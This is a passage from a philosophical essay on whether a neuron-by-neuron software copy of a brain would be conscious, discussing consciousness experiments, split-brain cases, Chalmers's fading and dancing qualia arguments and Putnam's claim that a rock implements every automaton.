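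The missing second burst was the most serious failure for workspace theory. When a picture vanishes, the person's experience changes, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal areas showed the predicted pattern, although 123 responded when a picture appeared. The team found the pattern in some visual areas, so their method could detect it.

The most serious failure for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain. This result is less certain because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas. But the theory's supporters had agreed that the prediction of lasting synchronisation was critical, since it concerns the connections that are supposed to make the system a unified whole.

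Ferrante and colleagues did not conclude that either theory had won, and supporters can still defend a modified version of each. The experiment tested predictions about where in the brain each theory's key process occurs, not the underlying idea. A defender of the workspace theory could argue that the workspace lies outside the prefrontal cortex, or that it broadcasts only a summary of what a person sees. Participants also saw every picture clearly, so the experiment did not compare conscious with unconscious perception. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

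Even results that clearly favored workspace theory would have left (4) unproven. They would have shown that broadcasting accompanies experience in living human brains. Those brains all have both the organization and the biology, so the experiment could not have shown which of the two produces experience.

### The cerebellum

Consciousness does not seem to depend on the number of neurons. According to *Filtering the noise*, about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement. The cerebral cortex has only about 16 billion. The cerebellum is also highly modular. *Cerebellar Functions Beyond Movement and Learning* describes its cells as densely packed into modules that lie parallel to one another.

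Yet a few people are born with almost no cerebellum, and they are conscious. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a man of 61 and a woman of 26 who each had only a small remnant of one. Both had slurred speech and poor coordination, and the man had severe cognitive impairment while the woman had mild impairment. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) describes a man of 48 whose movement, thinking and emotional development were severely delayed when he was young but improved over the years.

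People sometimes exaggerate these cases. Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, call it a myth that people can lack a cerebellum and be unaffected, because every well-studied case has involved problems with both movement and thinking. They describe the cerebellum as supporting speech and thought by making them faster and better coordinated. A simulated brain without a cerebellum would therefore not behave like the original person. But losing the cerebellum, which contains four-fifths of the brain's neurons, does not seem to remove experience, whereas a small injury to the upper brainstem can cause a coma.

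This shows that a person can be conscious without a cerebellum, but it doesn't rule out that a cerebellum has experiences of its own that it can't report. Still, the simplest reading is that a huge number of neurons in neat modules is not enough for consciousness, and both theories can explain why. The cerebellum's modules work side by side and have little effect on one another, so they don't form a strongly integrated whole. They also don't broadcast information to one another as a workspace would. If this is right, the "interactions" in (4) matter more than the "modules", and a simulation's neuron count is weak evidence of whether it is conscious.

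### Split brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 250 million fibres that joins the two halves of the cortex. The operation gives researchers a rare chance to see what happens when the modules remain but many of their interactions stop.

In the classic experiments, a patient looks at the centre of a screen while a picture appears briefly on the left. Only the right hemisphere receives it, and in most people the right hemisphere can't speak. The patient says they saw nothing, yet their left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, can pick out the matching object. Many scientists concluded that the surgery had created two conscious minds in one head.

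Other evidence fits this less well. In their review *Split-Brain* (2020), de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, who disagreed about whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two, noted that patients behave normally with other people and report feeling unchanged. Patients can also say whether and where a flash of light appeared anywhere in view, and can respond with either hand. They concluded that perception is largely split but control of action is partly unified, and that there was not enough evidence to settle their disagreement.

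They also suggested testing this by asking a patient to choose one of four options and to show the choice only by imagining something, then using brain scans to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres regularly made different choices, it would be hard to argue that they shared one mind.

Theories of consciousness disagree about these patients. Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory, argued in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) that cutting the fibres replaces one conscious system with two smaller ones. According to de Haan and colleagues, workspace theory seems to imply the same, because each hemisphere has its own prefrontal hub. But recurrent processing theory, which links consciousness to feedback within sensory areas, allows one mind to have experiences that the brain has not integrated.

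*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient, BT, whose surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming congested. About one centimetre of fibres remained at the back. The paper compares him with three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. In one test, researchers touched a blindfolded patient's finger and asked for the matching place on the other hand. BT was right 10 times out of 10. TJ, a patient with a complete cut, was right 4 times out of 30, although she made no mistakes in 26 trials when she could answer with the touched hand.

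BT showed no sign of disconnection in any test. The researchers had expected his hemispheres to share visual but not tactile information, because the remaining fibres mostly connect visual areas. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues) also reports that activity in the two halves of his brain was still widely coordinated. Michael Miller, one of the researchers, said in *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) that some signals seemed to take unusual routes from the front of the brain to the back, where they may have crossed to the other half.

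BT had had six years to recover. Other patients with a similar remnant showed some disconnection when researchers tested them within months of surgery, so his brain may have learned to use the surviving fibres for new purposes. A remnant might also need to be above a certain size to be enough. Either way, the original wiring between the hemispheres seems to matter less than whether information passes between them. This fits well with the idea that functional organization is what matters, since a brain can apparently replace one route with another and keep working as a whole.

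But the tests measured behaviour. Bekir and colleagues define "functional unity" as the absence of disconnection symptoms, while according to the headline of Fernandez's article, a few fibres can "unify consciousness". This is the same leap from step (3) to step (6) that anyone making the argument about the copy has to justify. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the neuroscientist Christof Koch describes partial and complete split-brain patients as evidence for integrated information theory. The results fit a sudden change from two minds to one, but they also fit a more ordinary explanation. Whether there is one mind or two, the hemispheres can coordinate better once the connection between them carries enough information.

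### Could one module be conscious by itself?

If a split brain does contain two minds, then half of the cortex can be conscious without the other half. Surgery for severe childhood epilepsy provides better evidence of this. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect all or part of one hemisphere's cortex from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The connected hemisphere still supports a conscious person who can talk about their experiences, but nobody can communicate with the isolated cortex.

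*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) reports scalp recordings of electrical activity in 10 children before and after this surgery. The children were awake, but the isolated cortex produced large, slow waves, fewer than two a second, like those of deep sleep. The researchers also measured how steeply the signal's strength fell at higher frequencies, which tends to track how conscious a person is. The values on the isolated side were typical of deep anaesthesia or a vegetative state, while activity on the connected side looked like that of an awake brain.

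Evidence from functional MRI is more ambiguous. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. These regions were still active together in the eight isolated hemispheres they could examine. They consider this shared activity necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues point out that similar networks can persist during coma and general anaesthesia.

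The isolated cortex is therefore probably unconscious or much less conscious than normal, though people do sometimes report dreams after waking from deep sleep. If so, the reason may be that the surgery also cuts it off from the brainstem and thalamus, which keep the cortex awake. Its small size or number of modules may not be the reason, since the other hemisphere is conscious on its own. A module's structure may not be enough to make it conscious without support like that from the brainstem and thalamus. A copy of the cortex alone might have the same problem, even if every neuron were correct.

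### Block's nation

All the evidence so far comes from living brains. In his best-known objection to functionalism, from 1978, Ned Block imagined a very different system with the functional organization of a brain. The people of China agree to run an artificial body for an hour. Each person has a two-way radio, which connects them to other people and to the body, and follows simple rules about which signals to send after receiving others. If the body burns its hand, the signals make it pull the hand away and complain of pain.

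The individual people feel no pain, because they are only following rules about radio signals. It seems absurd that the nation as a whole could feel it. If neither the people nor the nation feels pain, then a system can have all the right interactions without being conscious, and (4) is false in the sense required for the argument.

Chalmers replies that it seems just as unlikely that 100 billion neurons could produce experience as that a nation could, "and yet it happens". So the oddness of a conscious nation is poor evidence that one is impossible. He also points out that we can imagine many things that the laws of nature rule out. Even if we can coherently imagine the nation having no experiences, it might still be a law of our world that anything organized this way has them.

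Some of the oddness may come from the nation's slowness. With 1.4 billion people and 86 billion neurons, each person would have to act for about 60 neurons. If they took one second to work out what one neuron does in a millisecond, the nation would need almost 17 hours to simulate one second of brain activity. In the hour that Block gave them, they would simulate about 60 milliseconds, which is too short for a thought. This makes our first reaction less trustworthy, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the people could carry on for years.

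Another response is to add a rule that nothing with conscious parts can be conscious, as the early functionalist Hilary Putnam had suggested. This would exclude the nation but not the copy, whose parts are presumably not conscious. Block thought the rule was arbitrary. He imagined tiny aliens who build spaceships that behave exactly like the particles of ordinary matter. If someone ate food made of these ships until their whole body consisted of them, it would seem strange to say that the aliens inside made that person's experiences disappear.

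Chalmers's reply removes a reason to reject (4) but gives no reason to accept it. Each of us knows from our own case that a brain can be conscious, but we have no such knowledge about nations or computers. Chalmers describes the debate as a stand-off between opposing intuitions. He tries to break it by imagining a conscious person whose neurons are replaced one at a time.

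## Would replacing neurons one by one preserve consciousness?

Chalmers uses this thought experiment to defend the principle of organizational invariance, which says that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same functional organization "at a fine enough grain" has exactly the same kind of experiences. Matching the brain neuron for neuron is probably fine enough, because it should determine everything the brain is disposed to do.

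Chalmers presents the principle as a law of nature, not a truth of logic, so it could hold even though we can coherently imagine a silicon duplicate of a brain that experiences nothing. He tries to show that anyone who rejects the principle has to accept something much harder to believe, but he doesn't claim to have proved it.

The principle could be false in two ways. A duplicate might have no experiences, or it might have different ones, such as seeing blue where the original sees red. Chalmers has a thought experiment for each case, both named after "qualia", the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as the throb of a headache.

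### Fading qualia

Suppose that a man called Dave has a silicon duplicate, Robot, with the same functional organization but no experiences. Now imagine turning Dave into Robot:

1. Surgeons replace one of Dave's neurons with a chip that responds to every incoming signal as the neuron would have. The rest of his brain receives the same signals as before.
2. They replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange signals digitally, so the surgeons remove the equipment that converted the signals between them.
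3. They carry on, and the patches of silicon grow and merge. Chemistry now matters only at the edges, where chips meet living cells.
4. They replace the last neuron, and Dave's brain is the same as Robot's.

Suppose that at every stage Dave has a throbbing headache and is watching a basketball game, with players in bright red and yellow uniforms and a shouting crowd. His behaviour never changes, because his functional organization never changes. But he has vivid experiences at the start and none at the end, so they must have disappeared at some point during the replacement.

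Dave's experiences might all vanish when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. The surgeons could then turn his experiences on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. They could also replace the neuron itself bit by bit, until they found a few molecules whose replacement made his experiences vanish. Chalmers finds this hard to take seriously, because any threshold, such as 25% or 50% silicon, would be arbitrary, and no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like this.

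Alternatively, the experiences might fade. Chalmers calls the person halfway through the process Joe. Joe sees pale pink where Dave sees bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels his headache as only a twinge. But he sincerely reports dazzling uniforms and a pounding head, because the processes that produce his judgments work just as Dave's do. He is therefore wrong about almost everything he is experiencing and has no way to find out.

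Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely, because rational people who are paying attention can generally tell what their experiences are like. Experience does fade when someone falls asleep, but so do their abilities, and they don't keep believing they are wide awake. Joe, by contrast, can still distinguish every shade that Dave can. Since both possibilities are so implausible, Chalmers concludes that Robot was conscious.

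Chalmers allows that there could be a range of cases between Dave and Robot, but he objects to what the middle cases would be like. He doesn't argue that many harmless steps must add up to a harmless change. His argument therefore differs from the old puzzle in which someone removes one grain at a time from a heap of sand and "proves" that a single grain is a heap.

### Could experience stop suddenly?

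Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses a proposal by Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez about how a tiny change might extinguish experience. Let H be how vivid a person's experience is, and let L represent the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero. Suppose that H changes over time according to

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

H stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. This happens at H = 0 and, if L is at least −1/4, where

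H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2

The plus sign gives a stable level of vividness, which is 1 at L = 0 and falls to about 0.71 as L falls to −1/4. Just below −1/4 this stable level no longer exists, and H drops to zero. Losing one more neuron at that point could therefore end all experience, although the equation contains no jumps.

Mogensen points out that nothing suggests vividness obeys such an equation. H also passes through every value between 0.71 and zero as it falls, so there would still be some fading. But the example shows that a sudden loss wouldn't require a strange new kind of law.

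Mogensen has another way of making a sudden loss seem less absurd. Suppose you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are just as bright, until no sentence is left. Joe's experiences might similarly stay vivid while their physical basis gradually decays, then disappear when too little of it remains. Joe would not be wrong about the colour of the uniforms at any stage. The analogy makes this possibility easier to understand, but it gives no reason to think that replacing a neuron with a chip is like pressing more lightly.

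### Searle's trapped patient

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle described a more frightening outcome, in which a patient's experience shrinks to nothing as silicon replaces their brain, while their behaviour stays the same. The patient realises that they are going blind. When doctors hold up a red object and ask what they see, the patient wants to cry out that they can't see anything, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object.

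Unlike Joe, this patient knows what is happening. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could correspond to this knowledge or to the patient's panic. The remaining neurons do exactly what they would have done without the surgery, and the chips only do the missing neurons' jobs. The patient's thoughts would have to turn from calm to horror without any matching change in how the brain works.

Searle also suggested that the chips might leave the patient paralysed. But then the chips would not be doing the neurons' jobs, so the case would be irrelevant to the principle.

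The two philosophers argued about this again in The New York Review of Books in 1997. Searle objected that when Chalmers says a person wouldn't "notice" a change, he only means that they wouldn't behave as if they had noticed. Whether conscious noticing always matches this behaviour was the point in dispute. Chalmers replied further on his website that he had argued for the match. Without it, he said, some bizarre and arbitrary law would have to give systems made of neurons and systems made of chips different beliefs even when they were organized the same way.

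Searle is right that the argument assumes that beliefs depend on functional organization. But his own story also doesn't explain how the patient could find out about the blindness. The chips in the visual areas send the rest of the brain the same signals that healthy neurons would have, so the surviving neurons receive no sign that anything is missing. Someone who thinks chips cannot support experience would do better to say the patient, like Joe, is mistaken.

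Searle also argued that people paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome are conscious although they have the same functional organization as unconscious people. But as Chalmers answered, the two groups share only their behaviour. The principle is about what happens inside the brain, and much happens in a paralysed person's brain that does not happen in an unconscious person's.

### Can someone be so wrong about their own experience?

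People with Anton syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual cortex, yet insist that they can see. If they can be wrong about having any visual experience, it may seem unreasonable to rule out that someone like Joe could exist.

Chalmers replies that a person whose ability to form beliefs is damaged might believe anything, including that they are Napoleon. Joe isn't damaged in this way, and he reasons as well as Dave does. According to Mogensen, the philosopher Ned Block objects that this reply begs the question. The processes that should inform Joe about his experiences are giving him completely false results, which sounds like a serious malfunction. Joe counts as healthy only if we assume that health depends only on functional organization.

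Someone with Anton syndrome can't describe what a doctor is holding up, so other people can discover the mistake. Joe, however, can read the scoreboard and tell two similar reds apart, and no test of his abilities would reveal anything wrong. The syndrome therefore shows that people can be badly wrong about their experience when part of the brain has failed, but not that they can be wrong when every part is working properly.

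But that difference also weakens Chalmers's argument. He treats it as an observed fact that rational people are usually right about their own experiences, but everyone observed so far has had a living brain. If experience depends on living tissue, the rule could hold for all of them but not for Joe. Even if we met someone like Joe, we couldn't detect his mistakes.

Integrated information theory implies that experience would fade if software took over the work of the neurons. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a digital simulation replacing the neurons of the theory's founder, Giulio Tononi, without his knowledge. Someone tortures him while the simulation is running. His living neurons then take over again, updated to reflect everything that has happened. Tononi remembers the torture and complains bitterly, although his theory implies that he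 felt nothing at the time.

Shanahan then offers him $10,000 to go through it again, with his memory of the torture erased before the living neurons take over. If the theory is right, he would feel nothing and gain $10,000, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept. He may be right, but a refusal wouldn't be good evidence against the theory, because someone who was 99% sure they would feel nothing might still think $10,000 wasn't worth a 1% chance of torture.

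Shanahan's other point is more persuasive. Tononi is certain that he is conscious, but not because he has measured the integrated information in his brain. The amount plays no part in causing him to say so, and his simulated twin would say the same for matching reasons. This is also a problem for other theories that make experience depend on something besides functional organization. If the material matters but makes no difference to what people judge, then Dave would make the same judgments about his experience whether or not they were true. Someone who denies that Robot is conscious therefore has to explain why we should trust Dave's judgments.

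### Is Joe a borderline case?

Mogensen tries to avoid having anyone in Joe's position. Suppose admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle gradually replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it is unclear whether it is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze statue of anyone else.

Now suppose that Dave's experience of the game is a particular pattern of activity across a living brain. As the surgeons work, the pattern keeps its shape and only its material changes. Halfway through, there may be no definite answer to whether the pattern is still brain activity, and therefore no definite answer to whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience. But he definitely isn't having a different one, such as seeing pale pink.

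On this view, no step takes the person from definitely conscious to definitely unconscious, and nobody is definitely conscious and badly wrong about their own consciousness. Robot can therefore be unconscious without either of the outcomes that Chalmers finds implausible.

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that consciousness can have borderline cases, because it seems that there must either be something it is like to be Joe or not. Mogensen replies that humans evolved from single-celled organisms by very small steps, so a sharp boundary would be surprising. And anyone who thinks that consciousness is a form of brain activity should expect borderline cases, because "brain activity" is vague.

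The order in which the surgeons replace the neurons causes more trouble. If they replaced all the neurons that handle vision and no others, someone who thinks experience requires living neurons would naturally say that Joe still hears the crowd but sees nothing. Yet Joe would insist that he could see, which brings back the problem Mogensen wanted to avoid.

To rule this out, Mogensen assumes a form of holism, on which the activity involved in hearing is conscious only as part of a brain-wide pattern that combines it with vision, pain and everything else. The whole pattern either counts as brain activity, doesn't count, or is a borderline case, so Joe's hearing can't remain definitely conscious while his vision disappears. People who go blind from brain damage are different because their brain-wide pattern no longer contains visual information, whereas Joe's still contains it, although chips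 now supply it.

Oddly, this means that replacing Joe's visual neurons could make it unclear whether his headache hurts, even if every neuron involved in the headache is still alive. In an earlier version of the paper, *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) called the need for holism "the greatest weakness" of this response and admitted to going "back and forth" on whether to believe it.

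However, Chalmers can't easily reject holism, because he accepts a version of it. Recurrent processing theory gives other people a reason to reject it, since it allows activity within the visual areas to be conscious without the rest of the brain. But if that theory is right, people may have experiences they can't report, which makes it less surprising that Joe could be wrong about his. Mogensen shows that someone can deny that Robot is conscious without accepting either of Chalmers's two implausible outcomes, but he doesn't show that Robot is unconscious.

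### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot has some kind of experience. Robot might see blue where Dave sees red, and the people in between might see intermediate colours. None of them would have to be badly wrong about their experience, because they would still see a difference wherever they reported one.

Chalmers therefore adds a second argument. He supposes that Dave and Robot are both looking at an apple, and that Dave sees red while Robot sees blue. He then compares brains that range from 0% to 100% silicon in steps of 10%. Ten unnoticeable changes can't turn red into blue, so at least two neighbouring brains must have noticeably different experiences.

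In a simple case, suppose that Bill's brain is the same as Dave's except that a silicon circuit replaces a small region. When they look at the same apple, Dave sees red and Bill sees blue. Surgeons now put a copy of Bill's circuit into Dave's head as a backup, with a switch that connects either the circuit or the neurons it duplicates. Dave sees a red apple while the neurons are connected. When the surgeons flip the switch, his working brain becomes the same as Bill's, so he should see a blue apple.

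If they flip the switch back and forth, the apple should keep changing colour for Dave. But he won't say anything about it or look surprised, because his brain's organization is the same as if nobody had touched the switch. Chalmers finds it absurd that a rational person could stare at the apple and not notice the change. He adds that the molecules in our own neurons change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same jobs. If experience depended on such details, the colours we see might be changing right now without our noticing.

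Chalmers admits that the argument doesn't rule out differences too small to notice, and that it doesn't apply directly to a duplicate that runs much faster or slower than a brain, because surgeons couldn't connect its circuits to living ones. The second limitation matters for the copy, since detailed simulations often run very slowly. He replies that we can imagine the experiment with a version of the duplicate that runs at the brain's speed. Changing only the speed might still alter experience, but he sees little reason to think that it would.

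van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, argue that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They call the person with a living visual cortex CarboBob, and the same person with a silicon one SiliBob. When SiliBob takes over, he sees a blue apple. To notice a change, he would have to remember that the apple was red. But remembering how something looked probably uses some of the same parts of the brain as seeing it. If his silicon cortex makes the apple look blue now, it should also make him remember it as blue.

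They also imagine a switch that instantly replaces Bob's whole brain with a silicon one. The silicon brain would be physically the same even if no living brain had come before it. So its owner couldn't be experiencing a change from red to blue, because someone with the same brain and no such past would have the same experience.

These are good objections to the dancing argument, because they explain why Dave wouldn't notice. They don't show that the principle is false, and van Heuveln and colleagues don't claim they do. They also do little to answer the fading argument, because Joe's mistake is about how his head feels now and doesn't depend on memory. Chalmers originally thought the dancing argument was stronger but, according to Mogensen, later preferred the fading argument.

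Performing the switching experiment wouldn't settle the matter. Chalmers says there is no point, because we already know that the subject would report a constant shade of red. He still thinks this report would be hard to dispute as evidence for the principle, but that seems wrong. The subject would give the same report even if their colour experience changed with each switch, so the report shouldn't change anyone's mind.

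### Could anything else do a neuron's job?

Both arguments assume that a chip can do everything a neuron does for the rest of the brain. Cao (2022) doubts this in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. Neurons do much more than send electrical pulses, and their signalling is closely tied to the processes that keep them alive. For example, ATP, which cells use to store energy, also acts as a signal to neurons. Nitric oxide, a gas, can carry signals from blood vessels to nerve fibres. Astrocytes, a type of glia, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviours. Neurons also change themselves as they work.

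A replacement part would have to do all of this at the right speed and in the space of a single cell. The electronic neurons that researchers have connected to lobster circuits had a far easier job. Running a detailed simulation of the cell on the chip might not help, because simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation.

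Cao points out that none of this contradicts organizational invariance. The principle applies only if two systems have the same organization, and it doesn't guarantee that anything except a brain could have a brain's organization. Chalmers makes the same point about the possibility that no computer could reproduce what neurons do. If Cao's doubts are correct, premise (5) would be false, so the principle might be true but wouldn't help defend the copy.

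How much this matters depends on how many of these details affect behaviour. If many of them don't, a chip can leave them out and the organization will still be fine-grained enough. A chip in Dave's head is also harder to build than a simulated neuron, because it has to detect and release real chemicals for the living cells around it, whereas a simulated neuron interacts only with other simulated cells. So an emulation might be possible even if gradual replacement isn't.

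If the stages between a brain and its copy could not be built, this argument would not apply to the copy. Chalmers replies that a practical obstacle, such as a lack of space for the chips, does not affect the principle. He argues that gradual replacement must be possible between some systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those. His reply is reasonable if the obstacle is an engineering problem, but less convincing if the laws of nature prevent anything except living cells from having the right organization.

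### From chips to software

At the end of the procedure, Dave's brain consists of chips, one for each neuron, with physical connections between them. The copy, however, is software that might run on far fewer processors than the brain has neurons, with each processor updating millions of simulated neurons in turn.

Chalmers extends his argument to a similar case, in which each neuron is replaced with a tiny person who does its job. These people then gradually take over one another's work, keeping written records of the state of each neuron they are responsible for, until one person does everything. Chalmers argues that if the original pattern of cause and effect survives, "even if it is only among a system of marks on paper", the whole system has Dave's experiences. The person doing the work does not, he says, because they only help the marks affect one another.

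Shanahan describes moving a brain onto a computer neuron by neuron. A tiny device beside each neuron sends the neuron's incoming signals to an external computer, which calculates the response, and the device passes this on to the neighbouring cells. Once the computer is simulating two connected neurons, it simulates the connection between them too. The devices gradually become unnecessary, until the whole brain is software. Shanahan moves the connections onto the computer as well because integrated information theory requires physical feedback between parts for consciousness, and a network of separate chips might still have that feedback.

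Dave's behaviour also stays the same along this route, so it seems to lead to another Joe, halfway between neurons and software. But Chalmers's case against Joe relied on Joe having the same functional organization as Dave. With separate chips, we can identify the part that replaced each neuron. In a computer, the same circuits may simulate one neuron after another, and a synapse may be only a number that the program stores and later reads. If the brain's organization doesn't survive this change, Chalmers can't argue from their shared organization that Joe must be right about his own experience.

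## Is a simulated brain more than a description of a brain?

Premise (5), that the copy has the brain's modules and interactions, would be false if a simulated brain were only a very detailed description of a brain. A textbook can describe every step of digestion without digesting anything. Similarly, a computer could store an accurate description of the brain's functional organization without having that organization itself, and premise (5) requires the computer to have it.

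### Water pipes and storms

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to pass out in response to the ones people pass in. Even if his answers were as good as a native speaker's, he wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either.

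One reply was that the program could simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered by giving the man in the room a system of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The rulebook tells the man which valves to open and close, and after all the right "firings", an answer in Chinese comes out. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the pipes do, or that the man and the pipes together do. He added that the man could memorise the whole system and do the firings in his imagination, still without understanding Chinese. In Searle's view, the pipes copy only the "formal shadow" of the synapses and leave out the causal properties that let a brain produce understanding.

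Searle may be right that the pipes understand nothing, but the man's own lack of understanding is weak evidence for it. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) imagines a man running by hand a program that is supposed to produce a toothache. If there is a toothache, the man wouldn't feel it, because it would belong to a separate mind that depends on what he is doing. Memorising the rules doesn't obviously change this, since one head might contain two minds, as some scientists believe happens in split-brain patients.

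Searle's other argument compared simulated understanding with simulations of physical processes. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. Simulating photosynthesis doesn't produce sugar. He asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

But some simulations do produce the real thing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that imitates the logic gates of a desk calculator. It answers 4 when someone types in 2 + 2, and it is a real calculator. Digital money is also real money, although a digital tikka masala can't be eaten. A simulation keeps certain relations between the parts of a thing, but not the material. Simulated calculation is real calculation because calculation consists of those relations, whereas simulated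 rain isn't real rain because rain is water.

The storm comparison therefore supports Searle only if consciousness is more like rain than like calculation, which is what the two sides disagree about. The calculator example shows that simulating something can be a way of doing it, but not that simulating an experience is a way of having it.

Searle also said that a calculator doesn't know that its "4" means four, and that people supply the meaning when they use the symbols to stand for numbers. If what a computer computes depends on how people interpret it, this is a serious problem for the copy, because whether the copy is in pain can't depend on anyone's interpretation.

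### Does a rock run every program?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any object runs almost any program. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers sets out the argument and tries to answer it. A finite-state automaton is a set of states with rules for which state follows which. A simple example uses an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock that sits on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07.

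1. Divide the seven minutes into seven stages, s₁ to s₇. Radiation and gravity from the rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, and the stages don't overlap.
2. Let "a" mean being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and let "b" mean being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
3. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton does.

The same trick works for any automaton that receives no inputs. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him could count as running the word processor Wordstar.

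If any such mapping is good enough, premise (5) is true, because the copy has a human brain's functional organization. But the premise is then useless, because a rock has that organization too and, by premise (4), would also be conscious.

Chalmers objects that the rock only happened to go through these states. The rock implements the automaton only if it would go to state b whenever it was in state a. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a state that was on neither list. Many automata also have rules for states that don't come up during a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules.

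This is a good objection to Putnam's rock, but Chalmers found that it rules out few other objects. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a long series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We can map the clock's states at one dial setting onto an automaton's actual run, and its states at other settings onto runs that could have happened but didn't. Every object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs.

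Requiring the right inputs and outputs limits which systems implement an automaton less than one might expect. A system that responds correctly to every series of inputs needs only a dial and a record of its past inputs to implement any automaton with the same responses. Two people with the same behaviour would then count as having the same organization if each carried a dial and a video camera, so functionalism would hardly differ from behaviourism.

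Chalmers's solution was to require the physical system to have distinct parts. In his combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of values, such as (1, 0, 1). A physical system implements the automaton only if a separate region of the system holds each value, and only if the values would change according to the automaton's rules from any combination, including combinations that never occur.

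### Two parts that swap values

The simplest interesting case has two parts, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step they swap values:

(x, y) → (y, x)

If the system starts at (1, 0), it alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A clock that alternates between tick and tock seems to do the same thing if we let tick stand for (1, 0) and tock for (0, 1), but the rule also applies to two other states.

| Present state | Next state under the rule | What the clock does |
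|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Tick is followed by tock |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Tock is followed by tick |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Nothing corresponds to this |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Nothing corresponds to this |

The clock differs from two memory cells that copy each other's contents at every step. If someone changes the second cell from 0 to 1 while the cells are at (1, 0), they end up at (1, 1) and stop alternating for good. Nobody can change only the second value in the clock, because no part of the clock holds that value alone. Pushing the clock from tick to tock changes both values at once.

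Adding a dial doesn't help. Suppose the clock is the first part and the dial is the second. From (1, 0), the clock moves to 0 but the dial stays at 0, so the system ends up at (0, 0) when the rule requires (0, 1).

Two parts with two values each have only four combinations, but 100 such parts have about 10³⁰, and the rules have to hold for all of them. A rock could not meet this standard for anything as complicated as a brain. Chalmers did find a loophole, in which every part records the state of every other part at each step. With three parts, the records triple in size each time, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. No real object could do this. Chalmers thinks a better definition would rule out this loophole even in principle, but he didn't have one.

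The copy does much better than the rock. Its memory holds separate numbers for each neuron. If an engineer changed one simulated neuron's voltage, the others would respond as they would in the brain, as long as the simulation was accurate. A film of the brain's activity would fail this test because changing one frame doesn't affect the next.

Chalmers's definition may even be too strict for ordinary computers, which often move data around while a program runs, so a simulated neuron might have no fixed region of memory. He suggests that the computer implements a more complicated automaton, which includes the record of where everything is, and that a purely mathematical relation connects this automaton to the simpler one. This seems reasonable, but he left the details for later, and whether the copy meets his definition probably depends on them.

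A system can also pass the test for more than one automaton. Shagrir argues that a single system could therefore have several different minds at once, and counts this against the view that the right computation is enough for a mind. Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter can support two minds, as when a computer runs two programs that are each complex enough to have a mind. This is strange, but it damages the view much less than having to accept that a rock is conscious.

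### Maudlin's Olympia

Chalmers's repair depends partly on counterfactuals, meaning what a system would have done in other circumstances. Critics doubt that these can matter to experience, including Bishop, whose reply to Chalmers is titled *Counterfactuals cannot count*. Maudlin had already built a thought experiment around this doubt. Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that the thought experiment doesn't rely on Putnam's claim that complex objects run every program, so rebutting that claim doesn't answer Maudlin.

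Maudlin argues that three claims can't all be true:

- Running the right program on the right data is enough to produce a particular experience, such as a toothache.
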